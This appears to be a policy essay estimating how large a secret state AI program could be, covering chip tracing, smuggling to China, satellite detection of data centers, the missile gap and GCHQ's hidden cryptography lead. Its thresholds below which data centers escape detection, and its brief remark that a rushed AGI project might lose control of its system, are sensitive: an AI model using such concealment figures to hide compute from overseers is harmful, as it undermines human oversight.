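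Each safeguard makes the project harder to keep secret, because every additional evaluator or congressional aide could leak the weights or the project's existence. The director will raise this objection whenever someone proposes a safeguard. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews American surveillance requests in secret, is an example of the usual compromise. Its judges are independent and can refuse a request, but they usually hear only the government's side and have refused very few. An AI evaluator with the same arrangement would be better than none, provided the project had to let the evaluator run its own tests.

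Classified testing and secret oversight would not reassure another country. China has no reason to trust an American inspector general's secret report, and the United States would learn nothing from a Chinese one. Each would have to judge the other's program from what it can observe itself, such as chip purchases and data center construction.

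## How large a secret program could be, judged from chips and data centers

A government can store a trained model on a few servers, but training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips. Outsiders can count these chips because TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced ones, three companies make the high-speed memory they need, and most of the biggest buyers publish accounts. Researchers can estimate how many chips the industry has sold, subtract those whose owners they can identify, and treat the remainder as a rough ceiling on how many a secret program could own. They can also look for the data centers that house the chips. Both methods help estimate how large a program could be, but not what it has achieved.

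### Chips without a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) do this subtraction in *How to Catch a GPU*, written for the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works on threats to human survival. Using Epoch AI's data, they report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips have known corporate owners. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unidentified owners.

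The units the paper calls chips are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or 25% of the world's total, which makes the total about 20 million.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the 4.5 million with more work, leaving about a million, which they treat as an approximate upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. They reached that figure by judgment rather than calculation, so a cautious analyst might prefer a higher limit. But a program could reach even one million only if it had acquired every chip in the world that remained untraced.

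The limit also rises as the industry grows. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. If researchers remain unable to trace 5% of all chips, the number of untraced chips will grow as fast as the total.

A bigger weakness is that the data show who owns the chips, not who uses them. When a lab rents chips from a cloud company, Epoch AI counts them as the cloud company's. If an American agency rented chips from Amazon or Microsoft, researchers would already have subtracted those chips from the total. The subtraction is therefore little help in estimating a US program, especially as Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States.

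The method works better for China, which has about 10% by the same estimate. Every other country, including American allies, shares the remaining 18% or so. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds up the sources of China's supply:

| Source | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 |
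| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million |

The total of about 2.8 million has a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million, and ChinaTalk doubts that public information could narrow it much. A colleague working independently reached about the same total by estimating what Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models. Still, Federal Reserve (2026) staff treat data on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because so much of the infrastructure is opaque.

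Rented chips would suit a secret program badly because they sit in other countries' data centers, where the operator can see who the customer is. That leaves about 1.8 million chips inside China. Most of these presumably belong to companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which need them for their own models. Epoch AI warns that its "China" category covers companies based in China and doesn't imply government ownership.

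### Chips smuggled to China

Smuggled chips might be the part of China's chip supply most attractive to a secret program, because they include Nvidia's best products and don't appear in anyone's accounts. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90% interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million). The median would be about a third of China's total compute and 3% of the world's.

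Epoch AI combined two kinds of evidence. The first is evidence of *diversion*, the point at which chips leave the legal supply chain. From indictments and investigative journalism, it listed 12 cases in which someone allegedly redirected chips to China or couldn't account for them. The cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for nearly 90% of that.

In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company in Southeast Asia, which passed them on to China. In the indictment, the prosecutors explicitly allege only that $510 million worth arrived, though they imply that most did. Supermicro's cofounder, Wally Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026). In the second case, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but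 Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Under Epoch AI's model, anywhere from none to all of the roughly 50,000 missing processors could have reached China.

After discounting the allegations for error, Epoch AI had to guess what share of all smuggling they represented. It assumed a median detection rate of 25%, borrowed from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its 90% range was 10 to 80% in the main text, though a note gives the upper end as 60%. This assumption affects the estimated total more than any single case does. If 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the total would be 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10%, 600,000 at 25%, and under 190,000 at 80%.

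The second stream is *resale*, the market for smuggled chips inside China. Reporters for The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times found roughly 70 to 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI multiplied a range of seller numbers by a range of annual sales per seller, from about 200 chips to 12,000. It then scaled the result up because it assumed only about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank whose work inspired this part of the model, had found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

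The diversion estimate has a median of 530,000 and the resale estimate 700,000. The two agree fairly well, but they aren't fully independent because both draw on several of the same cases and the same newspaper investigations. Epoch AI averaged them, giving more weight to diversion, and acknowledges that averaging narrowed the final interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the real uncertainty is probably wider.

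China's customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Customs figures can differ for innocent reasons, but a gap that large fits the other evidence of smuggling, and it covers only the route through Malaysia.

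The other public estimates are lower than Epoch AI's but well within its range. The figures below are medians in H100-equivalents, so the yearly figures don't add up exactly to Epoch AI's total.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both based their 2024 figures on CNAS's count of chips, but ChinaTalk treated each chip as one H100, while Epoch AI allowed for older, slower models. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is higher mainly because it assumes that more of the chips were Nvidia's newer B200s, each worth about 2.5 H100s. Each later estimate built on CNAS's, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. A single new case can also change the estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's median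 for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when news of the Supermicro case broke.

These numbers count chips smuggled into China regardless of who bought them, so they don't measure a state program. The evidence about buyers points mostly to businesses. One broker arranged a $120 million order for a maker of electrical appliances, and a seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. Chinese law doesn't prohibit selling the chips, so ordinary firms can buy them without much risk at home.

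Some evidence points to buyers with links to the state, but the quantities are tiny. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, so the true number is surely higher, but even a hundred times as many would be less than 1% of Epoch AI's median. A classified program wouldn't list its purchases in public records, though, so the state's real share is unknown.

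A Chinese program could use Huawei's chips instead of smuggled ones, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output that year would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

### Finding the buildings

Chips also need a building, power and cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find AI data centers through news, company announcements and databases, then study satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Permits often list the address, the number of generators and the owner. The researchers estimate how much power the computers use from the number and size of the cooling fans, then use that figure to estimate the number of chips.

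Anyone watching Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia would have had 20 months' notice before the first chips started work. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, workers began clearing the land in October 2023, after an official ceremony. The first building was running by June 2025, an inference based partly on blurred fans in a satellite image. In August 2026 the site had about 81,000 H100-equivalents and used 170 megawatts (MW).

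But Huawei wasn't hiding the site, and a picture of a building doesn't show what the computers inside are doing. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes an even larger Chinese data center, with about 123,000 H100-equivalents, but identifies ByteDance only as "possibly" the owner and user of the chips. If a state program rented space in a commercial data center, outsiders might know the building well without knowing about the program.

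Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten used an older figure of 15%, so coverage has improved quickly. The missing capacity isn't evidence of secrecy, because Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and says many data centers below 100 MW attract too little attention to be included.

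Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a data center can be before each method of finding it fails. They assume about one kilowatt for each H100-equivalent.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Satellites | Power records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment is unusual for so small a building | A steady load, but factories and cryptocurrency mines have them too |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Looks much like a hospital or hotel | Resembles a large hospital or cold store |
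| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | One of millions of commercial customers |

A government can use satellites without anyone's permission, but to get power records it needs help from the local utility, which a hostile state's utility is very unlikely to provide. Human sources, such as whistleblowers, suppliers and former employees, become scarcer as a site shrinks, because fewer people work there and fewer neighbors notice it, but there is no particular size at which they stop being useful.

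There is little evidence for the 10 MW limit on satellite detection. Joshua Clymer built a program in 2025 to identify data centers in satellite images. It recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that, which used 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four buildings are too few to establish where detection stops, and the sample had none between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

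Searching a country for a data center is also harder than recognizing one in a photograph. If software wrongly flagged 1% of a million large buildings, analysts would have 10,000 false alarms to check.

All these sizes are based on the assumption that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state does try, outsiders can't rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect the upper end to be hard to conceal. They say this range is very uncertain.

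The type of chip also affects these limits. Huawei's site uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Memphis, uses about 0.85 kilowatts, according to figures from Epoch AI. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would therefore need around 210 MW with Huawei's chips and 85 MW with the newest American ones. A Chinese program would be considerably easier to detect if it relied on domestic chips rather than smuggled ones.

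### From chips to training runs

A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is about the largest that the evidence on buildings leaves open. Assume that each performs 10^15 operations a second and that training uses 40% of this peak, slightly more than the third assumed earlier. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, so the cluster delivers

$$100{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 8.64 \times 10^{6} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP}$$

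A cluster of 10,000 delivers a tenth of that. The table compares both with the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP and with Grok 4, a 2025 xAI model that Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The last row covers the unlikely case that one program had every smuggled chip in Epoch AI's median estimate.

| H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days | Multiple of EU threshold | Share of Grok 4 |
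|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 3.5 | 7% |
| 100,000 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 35 | 69% |
| 660,000 | 2.3 × 10^27 | 230 | 460% |

The smallest cluster delivers 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about what Epoch AI estimates was used to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The middle cluster delivers more than twice the estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which Epoch AI labels speculative. The middle cluster could match Grok 4's training compute in about five months.

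The results would double if the program trained in 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast. Epoch AI believes most frontier labs now do this. The middle cluster would then pass Grok 4 within 100 days.

Comparing a secret program with the models of 2026 is much harder, because the labs don't publish how much compute they used. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) describes the figures for most frontier models as proprietary. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest runs would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by the middle of 2026. The hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would need two years to match that, or one year in 8-bit arithmetic.

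That extrapolation could be wrong in either direction. Labs may have slowed the growth of their largest runs and used the compute elsewhere. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that labs use much of their compute on experiments to find better training methods, and that Grok 4 wasn't markedly better than models trained with less. So training compute is a poor guide to which of two models is better when their developers use different methods.

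A secret state program needs enough chips for both a large training run and the smaller experiments that show which methods work, including many that the labs have already done but not published. Unlike the labs, it has no customers to serve, so it can use every chip for research.

### General leads and narrow leads

These numbers limit how large an independent general lead could be, at least for China. A run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days would take about 720,000 H100-equivalents, or about 360,000 in 8-bit arithmetic. The larger number is more than Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips and about 40% of the total ChinaTalk counts inside China. The program would also need chips for experiments. If the state took chips from Chinese companies, those companies' models would suffer, and their foreign competitors would probably notice. If it put the chips in one place, the site would be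 three to six times the size of the one ByteDance may be using.

A secret program also has to keep growing to match the largest public data centers. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In September 2024, the record was 100,000 H100-equivalents. By late November 2026, Colossus 2 had 1.1 million. A government that hid one of the world's largest clusters two years ago and added nothing would now have less than a tenth of the computing capacity of the largest public one.

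An analyst who hears that China has secretly overtaken the labs in general capability should therefore ask where the chips are. The claim could be true even without a good answer, because a program with much better training methods could need far fewer chips. If its methods were ten times as efficient, 100,000 H100-equivalents would do the work of a million. But that would require a major discovery that nobody else has made and nobody has leaked, so the analyst should look for evidence of such a discovery.

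Chip supply would limit a secret program much less in the United States, where the program could use chips that cloud companies already own. Epoch AI's cost model implies that a 100 MW data center, which would hold roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, would cost about $3.8 billion, so a cluster of a million would cost nearly $40 billion. The Pentagon could afford the smaller one without much trouble, but the larger one would be hard to keep out of the accounts of the companies that supplied it.

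Chip counts hardly help to detect narrow leads. The contractor in the earlier example, who uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP to specialize a model for cyber attacks, would need 10,000 H100-equivalents for less than six months. Training a smaller model for one task with 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP takes 1,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days, and satellites can't reliably pick out a site that size. Some discoveries need no special hardware. British codebreakers, for example, found a new kind of cryptography with little more than pen and paper.

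Threat assessments should therefore treat claims of a secret general lead differently from claims of a secret specialized tool. Satellite images and sales records can make a general lead look improbable, and this evidence improves as more researchers compile it. But failing to find suspicious data centers is almost no evidence against a secret tool for breaking into networks or designing a pathogen. Analysts have to judge that risk from other signs, such as the unusual intrusions discussed earlier, and they may find nothing even if the tool exists.

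## The missile gap, a hidden lead that did not exist

Between 1957 and 1961, many American officials and politicians believed that the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, a large lead in nuclear-armed intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which they called the missile gap. In February 1960, US intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 ICBM launchers by the middle of 1961, but the Soviets had only four. Declassified records show how this mistake happened, and analysts could make the same kind of mistake about a secret AI program.

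### From the first forecasts to the satellite photographs

The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. In December the CIA, the State Department and the military services issued *The Soviet ICBM Program* (CIA, 1957), a special National Intelligence Estimate for the president and his advisers. They expected the first ten missiles to be ready for use between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They thought the Soviets could probably have 100 about a year later, and 500 two or three years after the first ten.

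The agencies had chosen these round numbers, 100 and 500, arbitrarily and then worked out how soon Soviet industry could reach them. They used the same numbers in an August 1958 estimate, which the State Department later published as *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*. They explained in a footnote that the numbers reflected how many missiles the Soviets could build, not how many they were expected to build. They also admitted that they had no direct evidence that the Soviets were preparing to produce or deploy the missiles.

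Politicians mostly ignored the footnote. In 1959 Defense Secretary Neil McElroy testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. That February Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had boasted that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. By June the CIA's analysts had accepted his claim as fact, according to *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975). They had some reason to believe him, because earlier Soviet announcements about missile tests had generally been true.

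But the Soviets were testing fewer missiles than expected. After only three more successful firings, analysts pushed back their date for the first usable missiles by six months (CIA, 1959). In November 1958 a panel of missile experts predicted 20 to 30 further tests by the following July. By August 1959 the Soviets had carried out 15. The panel correctly concluded that this was not a crash program, but it still thought the Soviets might have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

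The agencies now disagreed openly about how many missiles the Soviets would build. In the February 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, most agencies expected enough to deter an American attack or to strike first if the Soviets thought one was coming. The Air Force expected many more because it thought the Soviets wanted decisive superiority. By August the agencies were so divided that *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* presented three possible Soviet programs and included 36 dissenting footnotes.

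By April 1960 analysts had reviewed about 95 suspected Soviet launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile branch, calculated that a force of 500 missiles might require up to 500,000 construction workers, but analysts saw no sign of such an effort. On May 1 the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane on its way to photograph suspected sites, and the flights over Soviet territory ended.

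Better evidence arrived over the following year. In August 1960 the first fully successful Corona spy satellite took more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights had, according to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, another CIA history. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. That September, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the agencies' estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

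The table compares the forecasts with the numbers analysts established later. The August 1960 figures for mid-1961 come from a CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960, most agencies | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960, CIA | 150 | 400 |
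| August 1960, Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961, main estimate | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| June 1961, Air Force | at least 120 | 550 |
| September 1961, main estimate | 10–25 (in September) | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | about 50 | about 250 |
| Actual number | 4 | 91 |

The Army and Navy made the most accurate forecast in 1960, but even they predicted more than ten times the actual number of Soviet launchers for 1961. According to Bird and Bird, the United States was ahead in missiles by 1961, and probably as early as 1959.

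### Why the error lasted

The agencies mistook Soviet production capacity for actual production. Parkinson and Potter report that in the February 1960 estimate, the low figures assumed the output of one missile factory and the high figures assumed two. Everyone agreed that the Soviets had enough industry to build even the larger force the Air Force estimated. But around 1958 the Soviets had apparently decided to build only a few of their first ICBM, the SS-6, and wait for a better one. The SS-6 flew well, but its fuel couldn't stay in the missile for long, and it needed enormous support facilities. American analysts saw the Soviets continue to test it and assumed they would deploy it widely.

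An analyst could make the same mistake with AI chips that politicians made with the 500 missiles, by repeating Koopmanschap and Barten's ceiling of a million untraced chips as an estimate of how many China has.

The Air Force also treated the lack of evidence as a sign of successful Soviet secrecy. It argued that the launch sites existed in places American cameras hadn't reached. For a while this was a reasonable argument, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a missile force occupies *n* separate complexes, and cameras have covered a share *c* of the places where they might be. If the complexes are no more likely to be in the uncovered places, then

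$$\text{chance of missing every complex} = (1-c)^n$$

A force of 140 launchers, with eight at each complex, would need about 17 complexes. If the U-2s had covered a tenth of the likely area (a figure chosen for illustration), their chance of missing every complex would have been about 17%. By September 1961 the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half the likely area. With half covered, the chance of missing all 17 falls to about 1 in 130,000. If there were only two complexes, the chance of missing both would still be one in four, so the agencies sensibly allowed for a few they hadn't found.

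This kind of search is less informative about a secret AI program, which might need only one large site. Even if a hidden data center were as easy to find as any other, it would be missing from Epoch AI's database about half the time.

Money and politics also favored high figures. According to Bird and Bird, the military services believed that forecasts of Soviet strength would affect their share of the defense budget. The Air Force operated America's bombers and ICBMs, so it had the most to gain from a large Soviet force. But the Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so their low forecasts also served their interests and don't prove they were more objective. Senators who opposed President Eisenhower's defense policy, including John F. Kennedy, could use the high figures against him. Many of these people probably believed the figures, which made their interests harder to separate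 from their judgment.

### What the false alarm cost

The missile gap controversy did its clearest damage in May 1960, when the Soviets shot down a U-2 and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers. Parkinson and Potter trace the flight directly to the controversy. A summit in Paris between Eisenhower and Khrushchev collapsed two weeks later. Eisenhower had earlier stopped the flights for 16 months, partly in the hope of an arms control agreement, but relented as the pressure to find the missiles grew.

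It is harder to know how much the belief added to America's missile force. Bird and Bird report that the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programs after the Soviet successes of 1957. But those successes were real, and work on the Atlas and Polaris missiles had begun before them. In a popular history, Gresham reports that the Strategic Air Command wanted 10,000 Minuteman missiles, ten times the number the United States built. That suggests civilian leaders resisted the most extreme demands.

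Historians disagree about why the Kennedy administration still built so many missiles. Desmond Ball, who studied its missile decisions, argued that the final number was mainly a political compromise with the Air Force and Congress. The timing supports him, because the administration settled on 1,000 Minutemen well after the September 1961 estimate. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, gave more weight to uncertainty. In a 1967 speech he said that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. Both could be right, since a program started because of a false alarm acquires contractors, bases and supporters that remain after officials discover the mistake.

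The Soviets did eventually build a large force. A later estimate published by the State Department put the number of Soviet launchers at 205 to 235 in mid-1964, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. Someone who had believed in the missile gap could say the warnings were only premature. The American build-up may also have led the Soviets to build more than they otherwise would have. Khrushchev's boasts may have hurt his own country, because they encouraged a richer rival to arm while the Soviets were behind.

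Fear of a concealed rival has consequences even if the rival doesn't exist, because governments often have to act before they can check. A false report of a rival's secret AI program could prompt a lab to end a safety delay or a government to start a secret program of its own. Another government might discover that program and start one in response.

Ignoring such reports would also be dangerous, since some secret weapons programs have been real. But officials can choose responses that would still make sense if the report were false. Better security for model weights protects against ordinary thieves as well as a secret state program, whereas weaker safety testing is hard to justify if there is no rival. Officials can also fund better intelligence. The Corona satellites did far more to settle the missile gap than several years of argument over the same thin evidence.

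Analysts can write down in advance the signs they would expect from a real program, as the missile panel did when it predicted 20 to 30 tests. If the predicted signs of a secret AI program don't appear, analysts should lower their estimate, unless they have specific evidence of concealment.

### The 2024 call for an AI Manhattan Project

The first of 32 recommendations in the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 report to Congress was a "Manhattan Project-like" program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to MeriTalk. The idea matched a broad bipartisan desire in Washington to outcompete China (Axios, 2025).

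The commission's evidence about Chinese AI came largely from public rankings of commercial models. According to InformationWeek's *The New Cold War*, the commission noted that four American language models led the performance charts in April 2024, but by June only two were still on top, and the next five came from companies backed by China. The commission concluded that the gap between leading American and Chinese models was "quickly closing". The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* reports that the commission also described the two countries as "neck and neck" across emerging technologies, with the leader varying by field.

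This was evidence that Chinese companies were catching up, but not that the Chinese government had a Manhattan Project or that China had a hidden lead. To support either claim, the commission would have needed signs of a large state effort aimed at AGI, such as funding, chips or researchers assigned to it.

The commission reasoned about motives much as the intelligence agencies had in 1957. The agencies thought Soviet planners expected great military and political advantages for the first country with ICBMs. In the USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the commission argued that whichever country led in key technologies would tip the balance of power, and that Xi Jinping, China's leader, recognized the advantages. A country that would benefit from a weapon may well try to build it, but the Soviets wanted a large ICBM force and still chose to wait.

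In other ways the comparison with the missile gap is unfair to the commission. It didn't invent a number for a secret arsenal, and anyone could test the public models to check its claims about them. Its case didn't depend on China being ahead. If the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage, the United States might want to hurry even with a comfortable lead. The commission also had no equivalent of a missile budget to protect, although one commissioner, Jacob Helberg, was an adviser to Palantir, which sells AI software to the military.

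The original Manhattan Project is a more awkward precedent. Scientists urged the United States to build an atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build one first. By late 1944 American investigators had learned that the German effort was far behind, but the project continued, and the United States used its bombs against Japan.

A false alarm about AGI could be harder to correct than the missile gap was. Satellites could count launchers, but a photograph of a data center doesn't show how capable the models inside are. The response could also be more dangerous. The United States kept control of the extra missiles it built in the 1960s, but a government that rushed to build AGI might lose control of its own system. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) argues that uncontrolled AI could pose extreme risks wherever it is built, and recommends that an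 American project keep the option of abandoning the race.

Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project to have a division that tracks adversaries' progress in AI. Such a division could discover that a feared rival was weak or didn't exist. But its staff would have the same conflict of interest as Air Force intelligence in 1960, because a strong rival would justify the project's budget. Congress could reduce this problem by having a separate agency make its own estimate from the same evidence.

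## Public-key cryptography at GCHQ, a secret lead in ideas

Between 1970 and 1976, three employees of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography. American academics soon found the same ideas independently and published them, but GCHQ kept its discoveries secret until 1997. This hidden lead was real, unlike the missile gap, and it involved no launch sites or factories to photograph. A secret AI program could gain a similar lead if its researchers used only a few chips to find better training methods.

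### What GCHQ discovered

Two people exchanging secret messages used to need a secret key that they had shared beforehand. Public-key cryptography removes that need. The recipient gives everyone a public key for encrypting messages and keeps a private key for decrypting them. *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, on Simon Singh's website, compares the public key to an open padlock that Bob leaves at every post office, so that anyone can lock a box that only he can open.

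James Ellis got the idea for public-key cryptography from a 1944 Bell Telephone report on protecting phone calls. The person receiving the call would add noise to the line to drown out the speaker, then subtract it, since he knew exactly what he had added. Ellis recalled in his 1987 paper *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that this showed him the two sides didn't need to share a secret if the recipient took part in the encryption. He wondered in bed one night whether the same could be done with written messages, and proved within minutes that it could. But his proof relied on lookup tables far too large to build.

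Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, within six weeks of joining GCHQ. According to Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he did most of the work in one night and hadn't realized how many colleagues had already failed. His method relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is very hard. In a toy version, the recipient chooses 5 and 7 and publishes their product, 35. To send the number 3, the sender raises it to the 35th power, divides by 35 and sends the remainder, 12. The recipient raises 12 to the 11th power and again takes the remainder:

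$$3^{35} \bmod 35 = 12, \qquad 12^{11} \bmod 35 = 3$$

The exponent 11 works because 35 × 11 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (5 − 1) × (7 − 1). An eavesdropper would need the two primes to calculate the exponent.

Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key by exchanging messages in public. Both start with the same public numbers *x* and *q*. One person chooses a secret number *a* and sends the remainder when *x^a* is divided by *q*, and the other does the same with a secret number *b*. Each then raises the number they receive to their own secret power and takes the remainder again. Both get the remainder of *x^(ab)* divided by *q*. This is their shared key, and an eavesdropper can't practically calculate it.

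The table compares the dates of GCHQ's internal reports, as Ellis lists them, with the public discoveries.

| Idea | At GCHQ | In public | GCHQ's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, June 1976 | More than six years |
| A method based on prime numbers, now called RSA | Cocks, November 1973 | Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, April 1977 | Three years and four months |
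| Creating a shared key in public | Williamson, reported in August 1976 but devised earlier | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | Three months on paper, probably much longer in fact |
| A method based on the "knapsack problem" | Not found | Ralph Merkle and Hellman, October 1977 | None |

GCHQ's claim rests mainly on its own files, but the people with the most reason to dispute it have accepted it. Diffie acknowledged that GCHQ had made the same discovery, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

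### Why outsiders missed it, and why it brought so little

Outsiders had almost nothing to detect, because a few people made the discoveries with mathematics alone and GCHQ built no product that a rival could buy or study. GCHQ did tell its intelligence allies about the discoveries, and rumors eventually spread. Academics sometimes asked Cocks about the rumors but had no way to check them.

GCHQ gained little from its lead because it didn't use the idea. Ellis had hoped to reduce the cost of distributing keys, but computers were so slow that the agency would have needed special hardware, which it decided was too expensive. Cocks told *Chalkdust* that this was the right decision at the time. He learned from *Scientific American* that outsiders had found his method.

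In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Schneier (1998) argues that GCHQ had the mathematics but never understood its importance. Armies distribute keys through a chain of command and seldom need to send secrets to strangers, while businesses do so constantly. Ellis begins his story with the problem of managing keys, so Schneier goes too far when he claims that the British didn't see the idea as a solution to it. Schneier also points out that GCHQ missed digital signatures, which let anyone check who sent a message. Diffie and Hellman introduced them in 1976. The first military device to use public-key cryptography, the American STU-III, appeared only in the 1980s, after academics had explained the technology in public.

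The cases that become public are a poor guide to how much secret ideas are usually worth. Ellis explains that agencies normally reveal such work only when they can gain nothing more by hiding it, so these tend to be cases in which outsiders have already caught up. Some secret discoveries have been more useful. By 1974, IBM's designers knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful code-breaking technique. They used it to strengthen the US government's encryption standard and kept it secret after consulting the NSA. Academics published the technique only around 1990.

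### How much compute a new AI method needs

An AI program could get a similar advantage from a better algorithm, such as a model design or training method that gets the same results with less compute. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has warned that such research may need few chips. It cites a finding that about two-thirds of recent algorithmic innovations were developed with less computing power than 16 H100 chips provide.

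The finding comes from Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). He listed 36 innovations used to train two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he added up the operations used in the original paper's experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware. One of the 36 is the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Its inventors used eight Nvidia P100 chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, a single H100 could repeat all the paper's experiments in about 28 hours.

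Barnett concludes that even a strict limit of eight H100s per developer would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. He also infers that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states.

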